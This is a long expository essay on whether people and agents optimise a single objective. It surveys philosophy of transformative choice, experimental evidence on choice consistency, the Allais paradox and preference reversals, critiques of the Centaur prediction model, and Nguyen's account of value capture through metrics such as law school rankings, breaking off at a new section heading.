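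Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's method gives little practical guidance, since it requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to one. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando wants to commit 10% of his future pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, which favours charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. The same rule favours the portraits, although it seems reasonable for her to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory could accommodate that too, but only after Fernanda has judged which values are better.

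Another problem is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no way to compare utilities between selves, just as it gives none between people. Doubling the scores of Maya the parent and subtracting 5 leaves her preferences the same but changes her 3 and 9 to 1 and 13. With equal weights on her present and later selves, parenthood now scores 8.5 and beats childlessness. Pettigrew considers several ways to match the scales, including setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, though this would make a mild preference count as much as a passionate one.

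Pettigrew also worries that his method can give different answers depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. In an example from his 2018 draft, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1 if he ignores whether she will be an introvert or an extrovert, but adopting scores 0 if he separates the two possibilities. The drop depends on a one-in-three chance that he will become certain about Sophie's temperament and be wrong. If his later beliefs always match the evidence, adopting scores 2 either way. The problem can still arise when later selves make mistakes. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves cares about, but few people could do this for a self whose concerns they can't yet imagine.

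### Learning to love music

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually come to value something gradually, by working at it, rather than through a single decision. For example, a student might join a class on classical music because she wants to love it, though it mostly bores her now. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she only partly understands. The student wants more than course credit, but she can't act on the music's full value because she doesn't see it yet. She expects to have a better reason for listening once she has learned more.

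The student wants to hear what is good in the music, and she is still finding out what that is. Her choice could also be modelled as optimising a fixed aim, becoming someone who loves music, with the class as a means to it. This explains why she turns up, but not why she would probably refuse a drug that made her enjoy every symphony, which would achieve the same aim.

On Callard's account, some people have a reason to side with their later selves. An experienced music listener understands something she missed as a beginner, so her values are better informed as well as different. But a recruit to a cult would describe his conversion in the same way, and we can't tell whether he is right without judging the cult.

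### Sour grapes

People can also stop wanting things they can't have. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Under such a theory, there is nothing wrong with keeping something from people once they have stopped wanting it. The fox changes its belief about the grapes, but Elster was more interested in people who change what they want. Philosophers call these changed wants "adaptive preferences".

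Suppose a family forbids a young woman to go to university. On a common scale, she scores university 9 and working in a shop 4. Ten years later she scores them 3 and 5. She is a little more content, although she has no more choices than before. Officials assessing how much a university place would benefit her would find a gain of 5 using her old scores and a loss of 2 using her new ones. Pettigrew's method would count her new values like any others unless somebody gave them less weight because of how she came to have them.

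Elster distinguished sour grapes, where a person's preferences change without their noticing, from deliberate efforts to want less, like those the Stoics recommended, and he did not condemn all adaptation. A runner who takes up painting after an injury may be wise to stop caring about races. It is also easy to dismiss someone's contentment as adaptation just because we wouldn't choose their life. One useful check is whether the person would keep the preference if the missing option became available, though after years without it, even an honest answer may not settle the matter.

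Later approval can mislead in a similar way. Nudges steer people's choices without removing any options, and some of their defenders judge a nudge by whether people later approve of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew has tried to solve this problem with his weighted selves.

### Whether reason can judge ends

Fernanda, the music student and the woman in the shop all raise the question of whether some aims are better than others and, if so, how anyone could know. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". A thirsty man who learns through reasoning that a bottle contains poison will stop wanting to drink from it. But Hume thought that an aim that depends on no false belief cannot be contrary to reason, even a preference for the destruction of the whole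 world over a scratched finger. Many decision theorists follow him on this point.

Immanuel Kant thought that people could use reason to reject aims as well as to achieve them. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tested a principle by whether a person could want everyone to act on it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises. The test works more like a constraint than an objective, since it rules out the false promise but doesn't determine whether Maya should have a child.

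The philosopher Sasha Mudd applies this dispute to artificial intelligence in her Aeon essay *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (October 2026). According to the consultant Mark Neely's summary in *Boards ask how a model performs* (2026), Mudd traces much of the field to Hume's view of reason as a servant. Engineers judge an AI system by how well it pursues goals that somebody else supplied. Mudd argues that whoever controls the objective function then decides, often unnoticed, which ends are worth pursuing. In her words, "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". She also fears that people who get used to having their wants predicted and served will lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their support.

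Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, praised Mudd's account of both philosophers but disagreed with her argument. He didn't explain why in any detail, but his point that she should have discussed Hume's moral sense is fair. Hume thought that people naturally feel approval and disapproval, even of conduct that doesn't affect them, so his followers can condemn a company's objective as readily as Kant's can. Mudd's warning about who chooses the objective is convincing whichever philosopher is right.

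Ullmann-Margalit went further than Hume in arguing that nobody can justify their most basic values with reasons, because every reason already relies on those values, much as a proof relies on axioms. In *Changing one's mind*, Yemima Ben-Menahem (2020) replies that people's values don't form a tidy deductive system. People who gave up communism or life on a kibbutz usually saw where it had led, disliked the result and only then questioned its foundations. A follower of Hume could say that they were only using some of their values to correct others. That may be all the criticism of ends that most people need, and it doesn't require a single fixed objective from the start.

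### Judgement before calculation

The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei argue in *Choose Wisely* (2025) that even an ordinary decision takes judgement before anyone can calculate, much as Rittel and Webber argued about public policy. In *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*, Schwartz gives the example of a trip to the beach. Its expected utility is easy to calculate from its value in sun and in rain and the chance of each. But the person started with a free Saturday, and had to decide which options to consider and what mattered about them. Schwartz and Schuldenfrei call this framing, and point out that the formula can't be used to judge whether someone has done it well.

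Behavioral Scientist's *What It Takes to Make Good Decisions*, also adapted from the book, compares people who credit the formula for good decisions to a child who fixes a spare light switch to her playhouse wall and expects light. It then describes a graduate who uses a spreadsheet to choose between six job offers, entering how important each feature is, how well each job provides it, and how likely the job is to live up to expectations. Nearly every number requires judgement, and adding them up assumes that salary and good colleagues provide the same kind of value. Schwartz and Schuldenfrei would keep the spreadsheet as a reminder of what to consider, then ask how each job fits into the graduate's life as a whole.

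This is a strong argument against replacing judgement with calculation, but a weaker one against calculating at all. Schwartz admits that no rules clearly separate intelligent reflection from the unintelligent kind, so reflection needs checking too. He and Schuldenfrei also think that a person may sensibly reject a calculated answer that looks unacceptable. Ullmann-Margalit's paper shows the risk by quoting the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, who was halfway through a balance sheet about a job offer when she saw that it wasn't "coming out right" and that she needed more pluses on the other side. She may have been discovering what she really wanted, or rigging the result.

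### Putting the uncertainty into the calculation

Defenders of maximising can accept that people are unsure of their aims and include the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose Maya thinks parenthood would be worth 9 to her if she loved it and 3 if she didn't, while a childless life would be worth 7. If p is the probability that she would love it, the expected utility of parenthood is 3 + 6p, so she should have a child if p is more than two-thirds.

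Paul considers a version of this reply, which she credits to Harman. A visitor to Australia who has never tried Vegemite could list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as separate outcomes. Paul answers that the visitor still couldn't value these outcomes without knowing how intense each taste would be. But the visitor could list several intensities and compare them with the tastes of other foods. The resulting values would be rough, but Paul accepts rough values in ordinary decisions.

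Sarah Moss's argument, which the Stanford entry also describes, causes more difficulty. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have one can't simply use the 50% figure. Similarly, Maya may not know which parents she resembles. If her chance of loving parenthood could be anything from 50% to 80%, its expected utility could be anything from 6 to 7.8, so the calculation doesn't settle her choice.

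Better evidence could narrow that range, but it would not show how much Maya's future values should count. She might be certain that she would love being a parent and still doubt whether that is a reason to become one, as the man who feared becoming boring did. The weights in Pettigrew's method are not probabilities, though Maya could assign probabilities to different weights. For example, she might think there is a 50% chance that the right weight for her present self is 0.3 and a 50% chance that it is 0.5. The average is 0.4, which gives the two lives the same score. But this assumes that there is a right weight, and she couldn't find it by surveying parents.

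The optimiser's reply works best where people can easily find out what they value. The music student can attend one class, and Maya can look after a friend's baby for a weekend. When someone is unsure of their aims, the calculation will often favour experiments like these over an irreversible choice. But small steps can also change the person who takes them. The Stanford entry describes a couple who meet for coffee, then have dinner, and are still together decades later. No single step transformed them, but neither could have imagined the result at the start. If the student has come to love music by the end of the year, she may have discovered that it already suited her, or the class may have changed her tastes.

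## What experiments show about how people choose

Two of the claims about maximising are factual, so experiments can test them. One is that people choose as if they were maximising a single quantity. The other is that their brains compute this quantity and use it to choose. Most of the evidence comes from small bets, because researchers can control the odds and pay out real money, which they can't do for a choice such as whether to have a child.

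### Consistency in the laboratory and the supermarket

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices online. Each time, participants divided points between two accounts, and points usually cost less in one account than in the other. They knew the computer would pay out only one account, with an equal chance for each. Someone who didn't mind risk would put everything in the cheaper account, while a very cautious person would put the same number of points in both. Either policy is reasonable. The researchers tested whether a person's 25 choices could all maximise the same utility function.

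Choices with no contradictions score 1 on Afriat's index, and the coffee drinker's contradictory purchases scored two-thirds. Choi and colleagues found an average score of 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. Low-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points below high-income ones, and older participants scored 5.1 points below younger ones.

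Consistent people also tended to be richer. In 517 households, Choi and colleagues compared the consistency score of whoever managed the money with the household's wealth. After they adjusted for income, education and family circumstances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth (p = 0.017). Other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%. The researchers concluded that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life.

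Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this more directly. They gave a similar experiment to 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and analysed two years of the same people's meat and vegetable purchases. The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people who were consistent in one setting were no more likely to be consistent in the other.

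Chen and colleagues also compared each person's score with scores from random reshufflings of that person's spending. By this stricter test, 77% of the shoppers were approximate maximisers in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. Some of the gap may come from the shopping data, because the researchers had to estimate budgets from monthly averages and customers' tastes shifted towards vegetables in spring. But scores did carry over between similar tasks. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, and then between themselves and a stranger, and their scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41. The scores seem to reflect skill at a type of task more than a general ability to choose well, which makes their link with wealth harder to explain.

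*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) shows by example that a consumer's score on the index can improve while their preferences become less stable. A high score also doesn't show that a person is maximising anything. Someone who always puts equal numbers of points in both accounts will never contradict themselves, despite calculating nothing. The same is true of someone who puts everything in the first account even when points cost more there, which is plainly a mistake. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the test to catch such mistakes, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

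### Allais's two questions

A person needs only a stable ranking to pass these tests, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices to show that sensible people violate independence. The prizes are in francs.

| Option | Chance of 500 million | Chance of 100 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
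| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A, a certain prize of 100, over B, which offers a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose D, a 10% chance of 500, over C, an 11% chance of 100. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and people maximise expected utility, choosing A means that u(100) is greater than 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.1u(500). Choosing D means the opposite, so no utilities fit both choices.

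In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais pattern "fragile". In a famous version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 59% of 75 participants showed the pattern and nobody showed the reverse. But Blavatskyy and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller with small payoffs, in which only 4 of 79 participants violated expected utility when the money was imaginary, and 6 of 74 when it was real. The pattern is most likely with huge imaginary prizes, and tends to reverse if the riskier option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes.

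In Allais's second design, the experimenter scales down the chances of winning. Suppose people choose between £3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of £4,000, then between a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so anyone who follows expected utility should pick the same prize both times. But many people take the certain £3,000 and then switch to the £4,000 prize. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

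Random error could produce some of this switching. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors of the same size are more likely to change the choice. If 80% of people choose the certain £3,000, a standard model of error predicts that only 59% will choose the £3,000 prize in the second pair, even if nobody's preferences violate the theory.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024). They found no systematic preference of the kind Allais described. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations can be biased too (*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, 2026). They count the effect as present only if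 most people choose the safer option in the first pair and most choose the riskier one in the second. They applied this test to 143 experimental designs collected by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (*How common is the common-ratio effect?*, 2022), and found the effect in 41% of them and its reverse in 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the effect and its reverse each appeared 10% of the time.

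The effect therefore seems real in some conditions, but researchers had mostly tested the conditions that favour it. The leading alternatives to expected utility may not explain it well either. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports regularities across both of Allais's designs that no prominent theory predicts.

People could show a robust Allais effect and still be maximising a single objective. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility theory, people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give small probabilities extra weight. The theory still assigns each gamble one number and assumes that people choose the gamble with the higher number.

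### Reversals and loops

Preference reversals are a more serious threat, because they suggest that people rank the same two options differently depending on which question they are asked. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit psychologists' earlier findings of such reversals. One bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. Another gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Participants chose between such bets and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

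Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Among 44 participants with no money at stake, this happened in 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet. Grether and Plott expected real money to make these reversals less common, but among 46 participants who played for money the figure was 70%. The paid participants made the opposite reversal, pricing the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot, in only 13% of the cases where they chose the long shot, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

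Tversky, Paul Slovic and Kahneman estimated in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) that intransitive (circular) preferences accounted for only about 10% of the reversals. Most came from people overpricing the long shot, perhaps because a question about money drew their attention to the $16. These people may have a stable ranking when they choose, but anyone trying to maximise their utility would have to decide whether to trust their choices or their prices.

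Tversky looked for circular preferences directly in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising by 1 in 24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. People who ignored such a small difference in the chances would prefer the bigger prize in each neighbouring pair. But they might prefer the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, where the difference was obvious, and that would complete a loop. Tversky selected 8 of 18 volunteers because they had shown signs of this pattern in a first session, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed the predicted loop.

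Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose a woman's ranking of three gambles changes from day to day. From best to worst, she ranks them A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Her preferences are never circular on any single day, yet over many days she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. To rule out changing rankings as the explanation, the three frequencies must add up to more than 200%, as they would if each were 80%.

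Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the evidence could be explained by preference rankings that change but are always transitive. This supports transitivity well, but it gives weaker support to the idea that people optimise a single objective. A person whose ranking changes from day to day still maximises something each day, but no single utility function describes all her choices.

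### Allowing people not to choose

An experiment that forces people to choose can't show whether they were able to rank the options. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl therefore let participants leave some decisions to chance. The options were bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds. If a person finds two bets equally good, a small improvement to one should make them unwilling to leave the decision to chance, by the same reasoning as with the lawyer and the clarinettist.

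About half of the participants made choices that conflicted with standard models of complete preferences. They might still have had complete preferences if they disliked unknown odds and saw randomising as a way to limit their exposure to them. Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports that about half of the participants fitted a model in which people prefer one bet only if it is better across the whole range of probabilities they consider plausible. Mistakes and distorted probabilities could not explain the pattern.

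Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found that about 40% of participants said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, though not often. Indirect signs suggested incomplete preferences in up to 98% of participants, but the 40% figure is safer because the higher one depends on how researchers interpret people's choices. Nielsen and Rigotti also found more contradictions and reversals when they forced people to choose, so some contradictions in ordinary consistency tests may come from people who had no preference to report.

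People may be unable to rank bets because they don't know the odds, which is a different problem from having several values. In *Difficult Decisions*, for example, people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and those who showed signs of incomplete preferences were more likely to randomise on purpose. But Nielsen and Rigotti found similar results with known odds, which suggests that people's tastes can be unsettled too.

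### A common currency in the brain

In *The root of all value* (2012), the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher made the best-known case that the brain represents value as a single quantity. They argue that to choose between an apple and £1, the brain must put both on a common scale. They combined data from 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, rose and fell with the value people placed on different kinds of reward.

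These studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen. Researchers use a person's choices to estimate how much they value each reward, then look for brain areas where activity varies with those estimates. This can show that an area carries information related to value, but it can't easily separate value from attention or excitement, which also increase when people see something they want. Each point in the image covers a very large number of neurons, so food and money could activate different cells in the same place.

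Brain injuries provide better evidence that the area matters. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011), Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that patients with damage to the area violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference more often than healthy people did. The area seems to help people choose consistently, but it might do so without storing a single number for each option.

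Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv reject the idea of a common currency in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They point out that economists infer value from choices, so brain activity can track value even if the brain doesn't use value to choose. They propose that people and animals often learn directly what to do. A commuter who always buys coffee from the same kiosk may have learned to walk there after leaving the train, without comparing the value of coffee with anything else. Hayden and Niv also draw on research into rules of thumb, many of which involve comparing options one feature at a time without calculating an overall value for each.

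Hayden and Niv claim only that the brain doesn't represent value in this sense by default. So people might still construct a common scale when an experimenter asks them to compare snacks with money, and Levy and Glimcher's evidence is compatible with this. Their evidence would be stronger if the same neural signal predicted choices between new pairs of goods, and if altering that signal changed those choices.

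### People who want the best

Simon's distinction between optimising and satisficing also became the basis for a personality test. In *Maximizing versus satisficing* (2002), Barry Schwartz and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,747 people in seven samples. Their 13-item scale included items on high standards, difficulty choosing gifts, and checking other radio stations while enjoying the current one. High scorers, whom they called maximisers, tended to report less happiness and more regret and depression.

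Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz then followed job-hunting students in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), which began with 548 students at 11 colleges. Those with high scores found jobs with starting salaries averaging $44,515, 20% more than the $37,085 average for the rest, but were less satisfied with the jobs they accepted. This was not an experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, including how much they cared about pay. A higher salary also doesn't show that a student found the best job by their own standards.

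Later researchers questioned what the scale measures. Gergana Nenkov and colleagues (2008) found that it combined searching widely, finding decisions difficult and having high standards. Someone who struggles to choose a gift isn't necessarily looking for the best one. Dalia Diab and colleagues used a scale that covered only the desire for the best, and found little connection with unhappiness (*Are maximizers really unhappy?*, 2008). Schwartz himself, with Nathan Cheek, later proposed separating the goal of getting the best from the strategy of searching widely (2016). The original link with unhappiness therefore seems to reflect difficult searches more than wanting the best. The scale also relies on people's descriptions of themselves, so high scorers need not come any closer than others to maximising a utility function.

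### Predicting millions of choices

Most older experiments used a few carefully chosen gambles. Bourgin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, introduced a data set with over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. An example in *SimBench* (2025) is a choice between two gambles. The first gives a 95% chance of winning $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1, and the second gives a 95% chance of winning $21 and a 5% chance of winning $23.

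In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), a computer searched for formulas that predict people's choices in 8,931 of these problems. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, which fits better but is more complicated. Its version of prospect theory predicted the preferred gamble with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 82.33% for an earlier version that used a neural network.

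Simple rules can also account for many choices. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) studied three datasets on risky choices, with 686, 279 and 139 participants. The rules included picking the option with the better most likely payoff and comparing the payoffs that differ most. For 62% of people in the largest group, a few rules accounted for their actual choices better than they would have if those people had followed a fitted version of prospect theory. But the rules improved on two trivial ones (always pick left, always pick right) by an average of only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by even less in the other two groups. The 62% also fell to 23% when Seror allowed for the particular problems people happened to face.

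*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger attempt at prediction, called Centaur. The researchers built it by further training a Meta language model on written records of 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. They tested it on people whose records they had left out of the training. The typical probability Centaur gave to the choice a person made was 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models, and it did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also made good predictions in some experiments of kinds it had not been trained on.

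Some of this success comes from the records of each person's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage depends on patterns in these records. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, but it did better with the real instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

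Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show how a model can predict people's choices well for the wrong reason. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two gambling machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, but after 50 rounds the odds swap. If a player uses the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45, a model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right in 98 of 99 predictions. But if the model has to play the game itself, it will start on the first machine and never switch, because it has no aim and doesn't use the rewards that led the player to switch.

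When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about the same as people in that task (54.1 points against 52.8), so a model can match people's scores while behaving differently. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers's team also found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very unlike those of people.

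*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) goes further and argues that Centaur does the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about somebody else's choices. It accepts that Centaur may keep getting better at this. Predicting people's choices well doesn't require sharing their goals or knowing whether they have any.

Centaur can still help researchers find explanations that people can understand. Binz and colleagues used it to study an experiment in which fewer than 100 people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts. A mixture of two simple rules predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. One rule counts the positive ratings, and the other gives priority to the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings.

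This conclusion is doubtful, because they wrote both rules as weighted sums. Counting gives each of the four experts a weight of 1, while the other rule gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal mixture of the two scores is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The study may therefore show only that the weights in the original model, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, were wrong. To find out whether people were adding anything up, researchers would need other evidence, such as the order in which people looked at the ratings and when they stopped.

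## What happens when a score stands in for a value

Points in an experiment stop mattering once participants have collected their money, but people can find it harder to stop caring about other scores. Chess players and students both try to do well on a simple measure. A chess player may badly want checkmate for an hour and not care about it the next day, but a student who chases grades for three years may stop caring about most other things they valued.

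### Wanting to win for an hour

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On his account, a game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball through a hoop. The rules allow some ways of reaching it and forbid easier ones, such as using a ladder. Players accept these limits because they make the game possible. A marathon runner who only wanted to be at the finishing line, for example, would take a taxi. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits points out that choosing worse means to an end would seem irrational outside games.

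In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen accepts this as an account of one kind of play, though not of make-believe. He divides players by their motives. Achievement players want to win, for its own sake or for something like money or honour. Striving players take on the aim of winning because they want the struggle. Nguyen once took up racquetball with his wife, for health and enjoyment. If a professional had offered lessons to him alone, he could sensibly have refused, because beating her every time would have spoiled their matches. Someone who wanted as many wins as possible would have accepted. But Nguyen still had to try to win on the court for the match to be fun.

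Nguyen calls aims like this "disposable ends". People who have never cared about green cardboard tokens may care intensely about them during a board game, then sweep them into a bag when it ends. While they play, they also have to forget why they took up the aim. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that he kept giving his father money so he could bankrupt him again. That would be a sensible way to prolong the struggle, but it is funny because players are supposed to want to win and end the game.

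Games therefore show that people can pursue a single objective wholeheartedly, though they often choose it for reasons it doesn't include. Many chess players want company or enjoy calculating, and these reasons determine whether they play and when they stop.

Elisabeth Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that players can neatly separate a game from the rest of life. In her experience, even absorbed players keep thinking about their friends' feelings, and people who meant to play for the struggle come to really want to win. She dislikes Monopoly partly because playing it well reveals that she can enjoy being ruthless. Her objection leaves the two motives distinct but makes the boundary between them less secure. If an aim adopted for an evening's game can carry over into the rest of life, then an aim set by a score that someone checks all day presumably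 can too.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long holiday in Europe with two friends. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but both friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, and they had no comparable number for friendship.

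He calls this value capture, which happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has rich or subtle values, or is still developing them.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present a simpler version of some value, usually as a number.
3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Using a number as a target doesn't by itself amount to value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after years at a laptop might aim for more steps because "feeling better" is hard to act on in a busy day. After a few months, they can ask whether they feel better, and change or drop the target if they don't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy. He also describes a less obvious form of capture, in which people describe their values as before but apply them differently. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth while judging every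 article by its citation count.

Nguyen objects that people can't adjust an institution's measure to fit their own lives. When he started rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He was much happier once he looked for elegant climbs and tried to move with control. He doesn't object to getting values from other people, though. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he then worked out for himself what he loved in it, much as Callard's music student might.

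Institutions have good reasons not to allow such adjustments. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it covered less ground in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king could reward his soldiers more fairly in hides than in acres, but only people who knew the land could measure it in hides, whereas a distant official could compare acres. Nguyen argues that the features that make a measure useful to administrators also make it a poor personal value.

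This argument is about consequences, so it is stronger for some people than for others. If someone thrives on reaching 10,000 steps a day and loses nothing they care about, Nguyen has shown only that they were lucky the target suited them. He accepts that the benefits of value capture sometimes outweigh the harms.

### The law school rankings

His main example comes from American legal education. In 1987 the magazine *US News & World Report* polled 183 law school deans about the best schools, and 96 replied. The magazine began ranking law schools annually in 1990, combining opinion surveys with figures such as entrants' test scores and graduates' employment, and soon covered every accredited school.

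The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland interviewed 140 law school administrators, academics and other staff about the effects of rankings for *Fear of Falling* (2007). Deans had moved money into marketing, to impress the people who filled in the reputation survey, and into scholarships for applicants who would raise the school's averages. Many doubted that this was a good use of money. Some schools also gamed the figures. For a time, a graduate working in a beauty salon could count as employed, just like one at a law firm.

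Sauder and Espeland also found that a school's rank affected how many people applied, how many of the strongest students applied, and how many accepted its offers. A small fall in rank could therefore cause another, because a school that attracted weaker applicants would report lower scores the next year. Most administrators thought the rankings harmed legal education, but a minority thought they improved schools' performance and gave outsiders useful information.

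Nguyen relies on Sauder and Espeland's later book, *Engines of Anxiety* (Russell Sage Foundation), which draws on more than 200 interviews. He says there were no law school rankings before *US News*, and applicants chose between schools with different missions, such as corporate law or helping the local poor. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since Sauder and Espeland mention a 1970s ranking of the top nine schools. The magazine's innovation was to rank schools every year for applicants and to include schools that nobody had ranked before.

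Nguyen distinguishes the deans from the applicants. A dean who chases a higher rank to keep donors may have the same values as before. Nguyen thinks most applicants were captured, because in online discussions they seemed to care about rank itself. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about deans. Employers also look at the rankings, so a student who wants a job at a large firm has a good reason to follow them. To tell whether applicants care about rank itself or about jobs, we would need to know whether they would still choose the higher-ranked school if employers ignored the list.

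In 30 interviews, business school administrators reported many of the same pressures, but several publications ranked their schools, and the rankings differed. The deans thought this made small changes in rank less important and gave them more control over their reputations. Several crude scores may therefore be safer than one.

Law schools eventually stopped cooperating with the *US News* rankings, which one dean had compared to a cockroach infestation, according to Good Authority. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, announced its withdrawal in November 2022, arguing that the formula penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers. Harvard followed the same day, and dozens of others joined later. In 2023 *US News* cut the weight of its reputation surveys from 40% to 25%, raised the weight of employment from 14% to 33%, and gave full credit for jobs that schools funded themselves. It also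 switched to figures that schools had to publish anyway, so it could still rank those that had withdrawn, including Yale, which came joint first with Stanford.

### Scores people can't put away

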